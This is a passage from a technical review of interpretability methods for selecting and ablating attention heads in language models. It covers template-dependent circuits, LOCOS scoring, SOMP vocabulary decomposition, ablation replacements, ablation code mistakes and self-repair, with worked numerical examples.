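Changes of template were harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. They found that circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M, and concluded that averaging over templates mixes different circuits.

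This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The difference may be because they compared circuits built from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. An average over the same mixture of mechanisms can be stable even if it describes none of them well.

Prompt details that are irrelevant to the task can affect which circuits a search finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) repeated a gradient-based search on the indirect-object task, changing only the names in the prompts, and found different circuits.

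There is also evidence that some heads work the same way across very different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that explain a task with prompts that give examples of it. Some heads were active in both and wrote the same outputs, while unrelated tasks often used other heads. The study considered only heads that were consistently active on correctly answered prompts, so it selected for regularity within each style. It did not select for agreement between the styles, so that agreement is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the regularity within each one.

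One reasonable approach is to rank the heads separately for each template before combining the scores. If the same heads lead every list, the average reflects something the templates have in common, but if the lists differ, the combined ranking may mainly reflect whichever template has the most prompts or the largest scores.

### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), averages over many prompts, but first splits each head's output by the part of the prompt it draws on. They designed it for questions about a short passage hidden in a long text. Their prompts are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, with the passage at ten different depths. They keep only the trials in which the model's answer contains more than half the words of the correct one, so the scores describe only successful retrieval.

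The first step divides the head's output by source position. Suppose the model is about to produce the answer token $y$ at position $i$. The contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij} \, u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ measures how much the head reads from position $j$, and the rest of the formula measures how far what it reads there points towards the answer. Adding the contributions from all positions gives the head's direct score without the final normalisation. Gema and colleagues leave the normalisation out because they expect it to act almost like a single scaling factor at each step. But when they combine steps, those with a larger final state can count for more.

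The second step compares the passage $P$, which has $n$ tokens, with the rest of the $N$ available positions:

$$C = \sum_{j \in P} \phi_j - \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin P} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales down the contribution of the rest of the text to match the length of the passage. Without it, thousands of tiny contributions could outweigh a few large ones.

The third step averages $C$ over every correct answer token the model produces, across all trials that passed the filter. Each token has equal weight, so a four-token answer counts four times as much as a one-token answer. The scores can be negative.

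Gema and colleagues work through an example with the answer "Yuki", a passage of 12 tokens and a text of 3,000. They state that the numbers are illustrative and do not come from a recorded trial. The head gives a weight of 0.08 to the word "Kiasma" in the passage, and this position adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". All 12 positions in the passage together add 4.7. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3, which scales down to

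$$\frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 \approx 0.23$$

The contrast is therefore 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.47. Without the division by source position, the head's score would be 63.0, and 93% of it would come from outside the passage. An ordinary direct score would show that the head supports "Yuki", but not that the average token in the passage contributes about 20 times as much as the average token elsewhere.

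The contrast cancels a general preference for common tokens, but it also lowers the score of a head that gathers relevant evidence from across the whole text. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss such heads, and that distractors related to the answer can also lower a head's score.

### When attention is enough

A head's attention and its contribution to the answer can differ because the OV circuit transforms what the head reads. The vector it produces from position $j$ can be split into a part along the answer's unembedding direction and a part at right angles to it:

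$$W_O W_V x_j = c_j u_y + r_j, \qquad u_y \cdot r_j = 0$$

The contribution is then $\phi_j = A_{ij} \, c_j \, \lVert u_y \rVert^2$. If $c_j$ is zero, the head contributes nothing to the answer's logit from that position, no matter how strongly it attends there. The remaining part $r_j$ may still carry information that a later layer uses. A head may also attend to a position without doing anything useful, because its attention weights must sum to one even when no position holds relevant information.

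If $c_j$ has the same value $c$ at every position, the only remaining difference between positions is the attention they receive. The contrast becomes

$$C = c \, \lVert u_y \rVert^2 \left( A_P - \frac{n}{N-n} A_{\text{rest}} \right)$$

Here $A_P$ is the total attention to the passage and $A_{\text{rest}}$ the total attention to everything else. The bracket is zero when the head attends equally to all positions and positive when it favours the passage. A negative $c$ reverses the sign, so a head that favours the passage but whose output counts against the answer gets a negative score.

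Heads that copy tokens literally do not meet the condition for this case, although Gema and colleagues give them as an example of it. A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to, so it raises the "Yuki" logit when it attends to "Yuki" and has little effect on that logit when it attends to "Kiasma". Its $c_j$ therefore depends on the position. Elsewhere in the same paper, they make this same assumption about copying heads to show that their score agrees with an older one for literal copying. If the answer appears only once, inside the passage, the contrast depends almost entirely on the attention to that one token.

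The older score credits a head when its most-attended token is in the passage and matches the token the model produces. This works well when the answer can be copied. In Gema and colleagues' tests, the highest score was 0.97 on such texts but only 0.03 on questions that required the model to interpret the passage. Total attention to the passage, which does not require a matching token, was a much stronger alternative. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by it instead of by projection and kept the rest of their method, the selected heads were about as important as those chosen by projection in two of the six models and less important in three. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating larger groups of heads chosen by attention did more damage than ablating the same number chosen by projection.

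## Selecting heads by sparse decomposition over the vocabulary

Direct scores and LOCOS both start from a target token and measure how strongly a head promotes it. Basile and colleagues instead start from a head's outputs on many prompts and search for a few tokens whose unembedding directions, in a weighted sum, approximate those outputs. If the tokens are "December", "July" and "April", the head probably writes months. To rank heads for a concept, they restrict the search to words for that concept and measure how much of each head's output those words can reproduce.

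The search method is simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP). Joel Tropp, Anna Gilbert and Martin Strauss described it for signal processing in 2006, building on methods from 1993 that handled one signal at a time.

### Picking one token at a time

SOMP takes $n$ head outputs, $h_1$ to $h_n$, one for each prompt, and a dictionary, the set of unembedding directions it may use. For each prompt it keeps a remainder $e_p$, the part of the output that it has not yet reproduced. At the start, $e_p = h_p$. Each step adds one token to the chosen set $S$:

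$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{p=1}^{n} \left| u_w \cdot e_p \right|$$

Because the formula takes absolute values before adding, a token still counts if the head raises it on some prompts and lowers it on others. SOMP then finds the coefficients $c_{p,w}$ that bring the chosen directions as close as possible to the original outputs:

$$\min_{c} \sum_{p=1}^{n} \Big\lVert h_p - \sum_{w \in S} c_{p,w} \, u_w \Big\rVert^2$$

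Subtracting this reconstruction gives the new remainder, $e_p = h_p - \sum_{w \in S} c_{p,w} u_w$, and the next step begins. All prompts share the same chosen tokens, but each has its own coefficients. If a head writes "December" on one prompt and "July" on another, the reconstruction therefore needs only those two tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "France", "Spain" and "other", with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A head writes (2, 0, 6) on one prompt and (0, 2, 6) on another. The absolute dot products, summed over both prompts, are 2 for "France", 2 for "Spain" and 12 for "other", so SOMP picks "other" first, with a coefficient of 6 on each prompt. Subtracting it leaves (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Two more steps add "France" and "Spain" and reproduce the outputs exactly.

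The directions in this example are orthogonal, so refitting changes nothing. In a real model, the directions for related words overlap. Once SOMP has chosen "American", the refit leaves a remainder orthogonal to that direction, so SOMP cannot pick the token again, and a close variant such as "Americans" usually explains little of what remains.

The pseudocode in the original paper mistakenly refits the coefficients before including the newly chosen token, although the paper's formulas include that token in the refit. Followed literally, the pseudocode would pick every token twice, so 50 steps would produce only 25 directions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the method's developers, corrects the pseudocode so that each step adds exactly one token.

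### The logit lens as a single step

Basile and colleagues present SOMP as a generalisation of the logit lens, which they describe as equivalent to a single step of matching pursuit on a single example. With one prompt and no earlier steps, the selection rule reduces to

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \left| u_w \cdot h \right|$$

The logit lens computes the same dot products and lists the tokens with the highest values. SOMP extends this by summing over prompts and by removing the part of the output that the selected tokens already explain before selecting the next one.

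The equivalence is not exact, because the logit lens keeps the sign. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and subtracts 5 from the logit of "London", the logit lens puts "Paris" first, while matching pursuit picks "London" with a negative coefficient. A SOMP list therefore contains tokens that the head either promotes or suppresses, and the coefficients are needed to tell which. The logit lens also applies the final normalisation, whereas the SOMP formulas use the raw rows of the unembedding matrix. Leaving out the normalisation's learned weights $\gamma$ could change the order of the tokens.

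### Token lists for four heads

Basile and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on questions from TriviaQA and applied SOMP with the whole vocabulary as the dictionary. For comparison, they took the five highest-scoring tokens under the logit lens for each question and listed the five that appeared most often across questions. The table shows both lists for two heads, which they labelled "Months" (layer 25, head 14) and "Nationality" (layer 24, head 20).

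| Months: SOMP | Months: logit lens | Nationality: SOMP | Nationality: logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Sunday | British | American |
| July | breakfast | American | Americans |
| April | Oct | European | California |
| October | October | German | America |
| February | February | English | American |

The SOMP lists are easier to label than the logit-lens lists. The logit-lens list for the month head includes "breakfast", and the one for the nationality head is almost entirely about America. "American" appears in it twice, probably as two tokens that differ only in a preceding space. A third head, labelled "Numbers", gives "9", "1", "3", "7" and "five" under SOMP, but "8", "u", "u", "n" and "9" under the logit lens.

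Much of this difference comes from how each method builds its list. Counting the most frequent tokens tends to produce near-duplicates, because a head that promotes "American" on many questions will usually promote "Americans" on the same ones. SOMP is designed to penalise them. A fairer comparison might merge spelling variants before counting, or remove each chosen direction from the outputs before choosing the next token.

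The variety in SOMP's lists can also hide what a head does most often. For a head labelled "Politics", SOMP lists "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", while the logit lens lists "vaccine", "Covid", "pandemic", "COVID" and "Soviet". The repetition in the logit lens list suggests that the pandemic dominated the head's top tokens on these questions, which the label "Politics" does not convey. The four heads are selected examples, so they do not show how often SOMP gives a clear label across the model's roughly one thousand heads.

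### From token lists to a ranking

To rank heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to the tokens for a list of words, such as country names. They run SOMP on every head, typically for 50 steps, and rank the heads by the fraction of variance that the reconstruction explains. They do not write out a formula for this explained share, but the simplest version is

$$\text{explained share} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p \lVert e_p \rVert^2}{\sum_p \lVert h_p \rVert^2}$$

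The share ranges from zero, when the concept's words can reproduce none of the head's output on these prompts, to 100%, when they can reproduce all of it.

When the dictionary has 50 tokens or fewer, SOMP can use all of them in its 50 steps. The order in which it picks them then does not affect the final share, which depends only on how much of the head's output lies in the space their directions span. The ranking therefore involves no sparse selection, and a single least-squares fit would give the same result. This is the case for small concepts such as the ten digits used as class names in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten numbers.

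A mean logit over the list can miss a head that raises one country's logit and lowers the others'. Such a head's explained share can still be close to 100%, because the words' directions reproduce its outputs with a mixture of positive and negative coefficients.

The two scores can also rank ordinary heads differently. The next table again uses the invented vocabulary of "France", "Spain" and "other". Head B is the head from the earlier example, and head C writes the exact negative of what head A writes. The mean country logit averages the dot products with "France" and "Spain" over both prompts, and the explained share uses those two directions as its dictionary.

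| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean country logit | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 100% |
| B | (2, 0, 6) | (0, 2, 6) | 1.0 | 10% |
| C | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | −0.5 | 100% |

Head B's squared entries sum to 80, and the country entries contribute 8 of that, so its explained share is 10%. B ranks above A by mean logit but below A by explained share.

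### Size, purity and sign

Head B pushes twice as hard as head A towards the right country on each prompt, but most of what B writes has nothing to do with countries. B is the better choice for a researcher who wants the largest effect on country names. Disabling it would also remove a push of 6 towards "other", however, so A is better for changing country names while leaving other behaviour alone.

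The explained share ignores the size of a head's outputs. If head A's outputs were a thousand times smaller, its share would still be 100%, and it would rank first while contributing almost nothing to any logit. Reporting the squared length of the reconstruction (2 for head A and 8 for head B) beside the share would reveal a head that ranks highly but writes very little.

The formula squares lengths before adding them across a head's prompts, so a prompt on which the head writes ten times as strongly counts a hundred times as much. A head that writes country names on 5 prompts out of 100 and nothing on the other 95 gets a share of 100%. This helps to find heads that are rarely active, but a share can effectively depend on very few prompts.

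Head A promotes the right country and head C suppresses it, yet both have a share of 100%, because SOMP can use negative coefficients as well as positive ones. Copy-suppression heads such as GPT-2 small's head 10.7 could therefore rank beside heads that supply the answer. This matters for the next stage of the work, because an intervention that weakens a concept through head A would strengthen it through head C. Both the mean logit and the SOMP coefficients show the sign here. Requiring the coefficients to be zero or positive would leave head A at 100% and reduce head C to zero, but it would also penalise heads that raise one country by lowering its rivals.

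A large share of a head's variance may not account for a large share of its effect. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested this on the whole state of the final layer in a model with about 7 billion parameters. Deleting the direction with the most variance, 17% of the total, barely changed the model's prediction errors, while keeping only the 128 highest-variance directions out of 3,584 destroyed its predictions. A single head's output may behave differently from a whole layer's state, but this result is a reason to treat the explained share of variance as a description of what the head writes and to measure the head's importance separately.

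### Centring, and the earlier method for image models

"Variance" normally means variation around an average, so one might subtract the head's mean output before calculating its share. In the three-head example, this gives all three heads the same share. Heads A and C stay at 100%. Head B's mean output is (1, 1, 6), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which the country directions reproduce exactly, so B's share rises from 10% to 100%.

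Centring removes whatever a head writes on every prompt. This is useful if the constant part is a background signal unrelated to the concept, as in head B, but harmful if it is the concept itself. A head that writes (1, 0, 0) on every prompt always promotes "France", but after centring its output is zero and its share is undefined. Basile and colleagues do not mention centring, and their formulas use the uncentred outputs. Anyone repeating the ranking should check how the released code defines variance, because the definition alone can move a head from the bottom of the list to the top.

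The method's closest precursor, TextSpan, does centre the head outputs. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced it to study open reproductions of CLIP, a type of model in which an image network and a text network learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Head outputs in the image network can therefore be compared with the vectors for written descriptions, which take the place of unembedding directions. TextSpan starts with a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose vector's dot product with the head's output varies most across images, removes that vector's direction from the outputs and from the other descriptions' vectors, and repeats.

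TextSpan's removal step leaves the same kind of remainder as SOMP's refit, so the two methods differ mainly in how they select directions. On head B, the dot products with "other" are 6 and 6, which have the largest sum but no variance. The dot products with "France" are 2 and 0. SOMP therefore picks "other" first, while TextSpan picks one of the countries. This makes TextSpan better at finding what distinguishes one input from another, while SOMP also captures what the head writes for every input.

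Before starting, Gandelsman and colleagues also project each description onto the space that the head's outputs span, which discards the part that the head does not produce. Basile and colleagues describe SOMP as using each token's whole direction. A head in Mistral-7B can write in only 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and a token's direction will rarely lie entirely within them. Without the projection, even a head devoted to one token may therefore have a share well below 100%.

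TextSpan gave many of CLIP's late heads recognisable labels. One head's top descriptions were of photographs taken in Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul, and others seemed to specialise in counting, colours or shapes. Maiorca later used SOMP to label heads in what appears to be the same image model. Head 10 of layer 23, which TextSpan had associated with counting, was labelled as a number head, and head 11 of layer 22, which TextSpan had associated with colours, was labelled as a head for shades of grey. This agreement suggests that the choice between the two selection rules does not always matter, although both methods need someone to supply the descriptions in advance.

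### The length of the token directions

SOMP picks tokens by their dot products, which grow with the length of a token's direction. Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), and the dictionary has two tokens, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 4). The dot products are 3 and 4, so SOMP picks the second token, although it can reproduce only 10% of the output's squared length and the first can reproduce 90%. If every direction were scaled to the same length, SOMP would pick the first token.

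Signal-processing work on matching pursuit usually assumes directions of equal length for this reason. A language model's unembedding directions differ in length unless they are rescaled, and Basile and colleagues do not say whether they rescale them. Rescaled directions are better for describing a head's output efficiently, but a longer direction does give its token a larger change in logit for the same head output, so the raw directions are better for listing the tokens that a head affects most.

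The effect of a direction's length on the ranking depends on the size of the dictionary. The refit can multiply a direction by any coefficient, so length doesn't change how much a given set of tokens explains. If SOMP uses the whole dictionary, rescaling leaves every head's share unchanged. With several hundred words and a limit of 50 steps, length affects which words SOMP includes, and therefore the share. The mean logit depends directly on length, so doubling the length of the "France" direction would raise head A's mean country logit from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change in the head.

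### Averaging over the prompt

Each row of SOMP's input is a single vector, but a head produces an output at every token of the prompt, so Basile and colleagues average these outputs over the tokens of each question. In models that also process images, they average over the patches that the model divides the image into. Direct logit attribution normally uses only the last position, where the model predicts its answer.

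Averaging over the question can give a low score to a head that writes country names only when the model answers. Suppose a head writes (0, 0, 1) at the first 29 positions of a 30-token question and (6, 0, 0) at the last. The country directions explain all of its output at the last position, but only 4% of its average output, which is about (0.20, 0, 0.97). A head that writes country names while the model is reading, for example whenever the question mentions a place, would score much higher. The averaged score may therefore rank heads that recognise a concept in the question above heads that produce it in the answer.

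The wording around the question can add to this problem. The TriviaQA prompt begins with an instruction to answer in one to three words without explanation, followed by the question. In a model where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a head's outputs over this instruction are the same for every question. If the average includes them, every row contains a nearly constant component from the instruction. Centring would remove most of this component, and using only the question's own tokens or the last position would avoid it. Comparing the rankings from the last position and from the whole prompt would show how much the choice of positions matters for a particular concept.

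### Choosing the words for a concept

The ranking depends on the word list, and Basile and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy lists can bias the selection towards spurious or poorly represented concepts. They used country names for the trivia questions, took lists of colours and sentiments from an earlier study, and compiled a list of quantity words by hand. For toxic language, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to extract the harmful words from Mistral's responses. Their instructions to Llama included examples that listed "failure" and "wasted" as harmful, so the resulting list could include ordinary words. Heads that write those words in harmless contexts could then gain a higher share.

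If the model splits a word such as "euphoric" into short fragments, adding all of its tokens to the dictionary also adds directions for pieces of other words, and in some cases for single letters. SOMP can then reproduce the outputs of heads that write letters. In Gemma 3, Google's open model, Basile and colleagues found that the sentiment list could lead SOMP to select heads that specialised in individual letters and had no other connection with sentiment, so they restricted the list to single-token words.

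They report using this single-token rule only for the sentiment list in Gemma 3, and do not explain why the problem arose there. Gemma 3's vocabulary is about eight times as large as Mistral-7B's, so it should split fewer words. Checking how each model splits the listed words before ranking the heads would take little effort and would catch such cases. For countries, the single-token rule could leave mostly well-known names, and it would not address ambiguous ones such as "Turkey", "Jordan" and "Chad".

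Because related words have similar directions, SOMP can also give a high share to a head that barely changes those words' logits. Suppose "France" has the direction (1, 0.1, 0) and "Spain" has (1, −0.1, 0). A head that writes (0, 1, 0) changes their logits by only 0.1 and −0.1. Yet SOMP can reproduce its output exactly, as 5 times "France" minus 5 times "Spain", and gives it a share of 100%, because the small difference between the two words' directions is parallel to the head's output. Large coefficients of opposite sign can indicate this problem, and limiting the size of the coefficients would reduce it.

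Longer lists make such accidental fits more likely. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, 50 randomly oriented directions would on average reproduce 50/4,096, or about 1.2%, of the squared length of any vector. Real unembedding directions are not random, and SOMP picks the most useful ones from the list, so the share expected by chance can be considerably higher. A share of 20% on a list of 30 colours is therefore not safely comparable with a share of 25% on a list of 200 countries. Comparing each head's share with its share on unrelated lists, matched for length and word frequency, would show how much of the share is specific to the concept.

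The word list also affects comparisons between datasets. Basile and colleagues selected the 16 highest-ranked heads in the image-reading model LLaVA-NeXT-7B for each of six image datasets and found that related datasets shared more heads. MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers) overlapped substantially, as did two sets of aerial and satellite images. The researchers interpret this overlap as evidence that the same heads serve related tasks. However, each dataset's list consisted of its class names, which for both MNIST and SVHN are the digits 0 to 9. Their rankings therefore used essentially the same list, which would favour similar heads even if the model processed the two kinds of image differently. Ranking the heads for one dataset's images with another dataset's words would separate the influence of the images from that of the list.

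## Disabling the selected heads correctly

After selecting heads, researchers disable them and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The result depends on where in the computation they intervene, what they put in place of a head's output and how they measure the change. Later layers may also partly compensate for the missing output.

### Removing a head before the output projection

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads supplies 64 numbers to the layer's output matrix, which turns the combined 768 numbers into a 768-dimensional update to the residual stream. The first 64 inputs to the matrix come from the first head, but every head can contribute to all 768 outputs, so no block of 64 outputs belongs to a single head.

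Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before multiplying by the output matrix removes exactly that head's output. The code for an attention layer returns the finished update, so it is easy to zero 64 numbers after the multiplication by mistake. Suppose head A supplies 3, head B supplies 1, and the output matrix turns them into their sum and their difference. The layer then writes (4, 2), of which (3, 3) comes from A and (1, −1) from B. Disabling A should leave (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the finished update instead leaves (0, 2), which still contains part of A's output and has lost part of B's.

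Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. Huang used 200 prompts, each made of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the model should continue with the fourth. Half the prompts formed a discovery set, and Huang kept the rest for testing. On the discovery set, Huang disabled each of the 144 heads in turn, once before the output matrix and once after it, and recorded how far the average log-probability of the correct word fell.

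The correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The correct method ranked the heads almost identically on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so noise does not explain the disagreement. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the correlation between the correct and incorrect methods was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap. The figures may differ in other models, but the same mistake is possible wherever an output matrix mixes the heads.

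The wrong intervention also changes the model's output, so a drop in performance doesn't reveal the error. Disabling all the heads in a layer doesn't reveal it either, because both versions then remove essentially the whole update. Huang's code checks that only the chosen head's numbers change in the matrix's input, and that the model's output returns to normal once the intervention ends. Another useful check is to multiply the head's numbers by its slice of the matrix and confirm that the layer's update has changed by exactly that vector.

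### What to put in the head's place

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the prompt. The common replacements remove different parts of this sum.

| Replacement | What the head now writes | What the model loses | How unusual the result is |
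|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | Very, if $\mu$ is large |
| Mean output | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ | Usually less, though no real prompt may produce $\mu$ |
| Output from another prompt $x'$ | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | Whatever differs between the prompts | Natural for the head, but possibly inconsistent with the rest of the model |
| Inverted sign | $-\mu - \delta(x)$ | Twice the output | Normal in size, opposite in direction |
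| Mean query | An average of values that ignores the current query | The head's choice of where to attend | Depends on the attention that results |

Training does not make zero a neutral output for a head, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. A head may write nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it. Zeroing that head can damage the model even though the head carries no information about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore uses zeroing only to test whether the model needs the head at all. For controlled prompts such as the indirect-object task, where the question is what information a head carries, it says that a mean or counterfactual replacement is often preferable.

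The effect of mean replacement depends on the reference prompts. If a head pushes towards country names on every geography question, its mean output over geography questions contains that push, so replacing the head's output with this mean leaves the push in place. Using a mean over ordinary text instead would remove most of it. A study of a concept therefore needs reference prompts that do not all involve the concept.

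Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so it suits narrow questions such as how the model chooses between two names. It also adds information from the second prompt, so if performance falls, the model may have lost the right information, received the wrong information, or both.

One less common method is optimal ablation, which replaces the head's output with the constant vector that minimises the model's loss. This gives a cautious estimate of the head's importance, since any other constant would do at least as much damage. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also tried another less common method, replacing a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head. The model does produce that vector, but it may be unrelated to the disabled head's role.

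The choice between zeros and means sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B selected for a set of mathematics word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, with standard deviations of about 6 or 7. On a separate arithmetic test, it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The similar results suggest that most of the damage came from losing the part of the output that varies with the prompt, though they cover only one model and one small group of heads.

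### Inverting the sign

Basile and colleagues multiply the selected heads' outputs by −1. This inversion subtracts each output twice, whereas zeroing subtracts it once. In the two-head example from the first section, zeroing head A left logits of 1 for "Paris" and 3 for "London". Inverting it gives a final state of (2, −3) and logits of −1 and 5.

Inversion is therefore a stronger test than zeroing or mean ablation of whether a head can influence the output, but a weaker test of whether the model needs that head. A model that could give the correct country without its country heads may still fail when those heads push against that answer. Basile and colleagues note that the inverted output also reaches later layers, so its effect is not limited to this direct push. If a head suppresses a concept, inversion makes it promote the concept, whereas zeroing only stops the suppression. Effects measured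 with inversion are not directly comparable with those measured with zeros or means.

### Measuring how far a replacement moves the model

Even zeroing can do more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, replacing the value with $v$ gives a dose of

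$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner prompt. For example, suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement, 3 on its false partner, and a mean of 4.5 over all statements.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
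|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean, 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −4 | 4 |
| Inverted sign | −9 | 7 |

Zeroing this neuron reverses its signal on the true statement and makes its signal on the false one four times as strong. This happens because the neuron distinguishes the statements by values that vary around 4, so zero is far outside its usual range. If its values were 1 and −1, zero would be neutral.

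Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing a single neuron's value with zero or a mean gave doses that varied from pair to pair, some well outside the range between −1 and 1. A mean can also give a large dose when the pair's two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. The same calculation works for a head's output along one direction, such as the "Mary" direction minus the "John" direction. When paired prompts are available, computing the dose is a simple way to check whether a replacement removes the signal or reverses it.

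### Replacing the query

Gema and colleagues intervene earlier in the head. They replace its query, the vector that determines where the head attends, and leave its value and output matrices unchanged. They average each head's query over the tokens of a trial, then over 50 trials, and use the result at every position. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its query no longer depends on the text.

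Another appendix of the same paper describes setting the queries to zero instead of to their mean. A zero query gives every position the same attention score, so the head attends to all of them equally. A mean query can still match some keys better than others. For example, if a head's queries always favour the first token of the text, their mean will probably favour it too. Averaging the queries therefore does not guarantee uniform attention, although Gema and colleagues describe the result as approximately uniform. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which version the released code uses, and whether it applies the replacement while the model processes the prompt or only while it generates the answer.

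Making a head's attention uniform is an effective way to stop it from retrieving one passage, because the head then writes the plain average of everything it could read. In the invented "Yuki" example, the head's weight of 0.08 on "Kiasma" added 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". With equal weights over 3,000 tokens, the same position would add only about 0.005.

Replacing a head's queries is less effective when the head gathers support from the whole text, because the head can still output much of the same average. This weakness affects a control in the LOCOS study, where ablating the 50 most negative heads did no harm. Gema and colleagues take this as evidence that their main result does not come only from removing support for the answer. But these heads draw their support mainly from outside the passage, so replacing their queries may leave part of that support in place. Zeroing the heads' outputs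 would be a stricter control.

The term "mean ablation" covers several of these methods. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), it means replacing a head's activations just before the output projection with their mean. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaces the head's attention weights with their average pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the term for exactly uniform attention, and Gema and colleagues use it for a mean query. Researchers should therefore state which quantity they replaced and which prompts they used to compute the average.

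### A measure that can still move

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top answer is right. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task, it was right 99.5% of the time, so its accuracy could fall, but only if the ablation changed its top answer.

Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival 0.20, and disabling a head changes these to 0.45 and 0.30. The model's answer is still correct, so accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability of the correct word falls from −0.51 to −0.80. If the correct word's probability instead falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, the model's answer is wrong both times, but the log-probability falls from −6.91 to −7.60.

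Huang's model had near-perfect accuracy on the copying task, but its log-probability still had plenty of room for such changes. The mean was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44% for the correct word. Disabling one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability on the held-out set by 0.412 on average, which cut the correct word's probability by about a third. Disabling randomly drawn heads had a far smaller effect.

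A ceiling on accuracy can also make a negative result look stronger than it is. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* disabled heads that detect a sentence's main auxiliary verb in 59 models. All 59 kept perfect accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on, and the study concluded that the models did not need these heads for that task. But accuracy could have stayed perfect even if the models had become less confident in their correct answers.

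Disabling Gema and colleagues' top 50 heads already reduced Qwen3-8B's text-overlap score to zero, the lowest possible score, so any comparison between selection methods has to use smaller groups of heads.

Log-probability treats a fall from 60% to 30% the same as a fall from 0.06% to 0.03%, although only the first is likely to matter to a user. When the probability is very low, it measures confidence in an answer that the model never gives. It can also fall because an ablation raises the logits of unrelated words, which would not change the logit difference between two candidate answers. Reporting accuracy alongside a continuous measure shows whether the model's confidence changed and whether the change affected its answers.

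### Why a large contribution can have a small effect

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. If later parts of the model respond to its removal by adding 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.5. This response, called self-repair, can make an ablation understate what a head contributes in the intact model.

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are an early example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured their response with new prompts. Disabling the three original name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

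In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a similar response between whole layers of Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they replaced a layer's output with its output from another prompt for the same task, other layers compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the model's top prediction. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used replacement outputs from general text and concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single cause. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as the most systematic study before their own.

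One cause is the final normalisation, which enlarges every remaining contribution when its divisor shrinks. Another is reduced suppression. For example, when the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the copy-suppression head 10.7 suppresses it less. Rushing and Nanda found feed-forward neurons that similarly oppose an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed.

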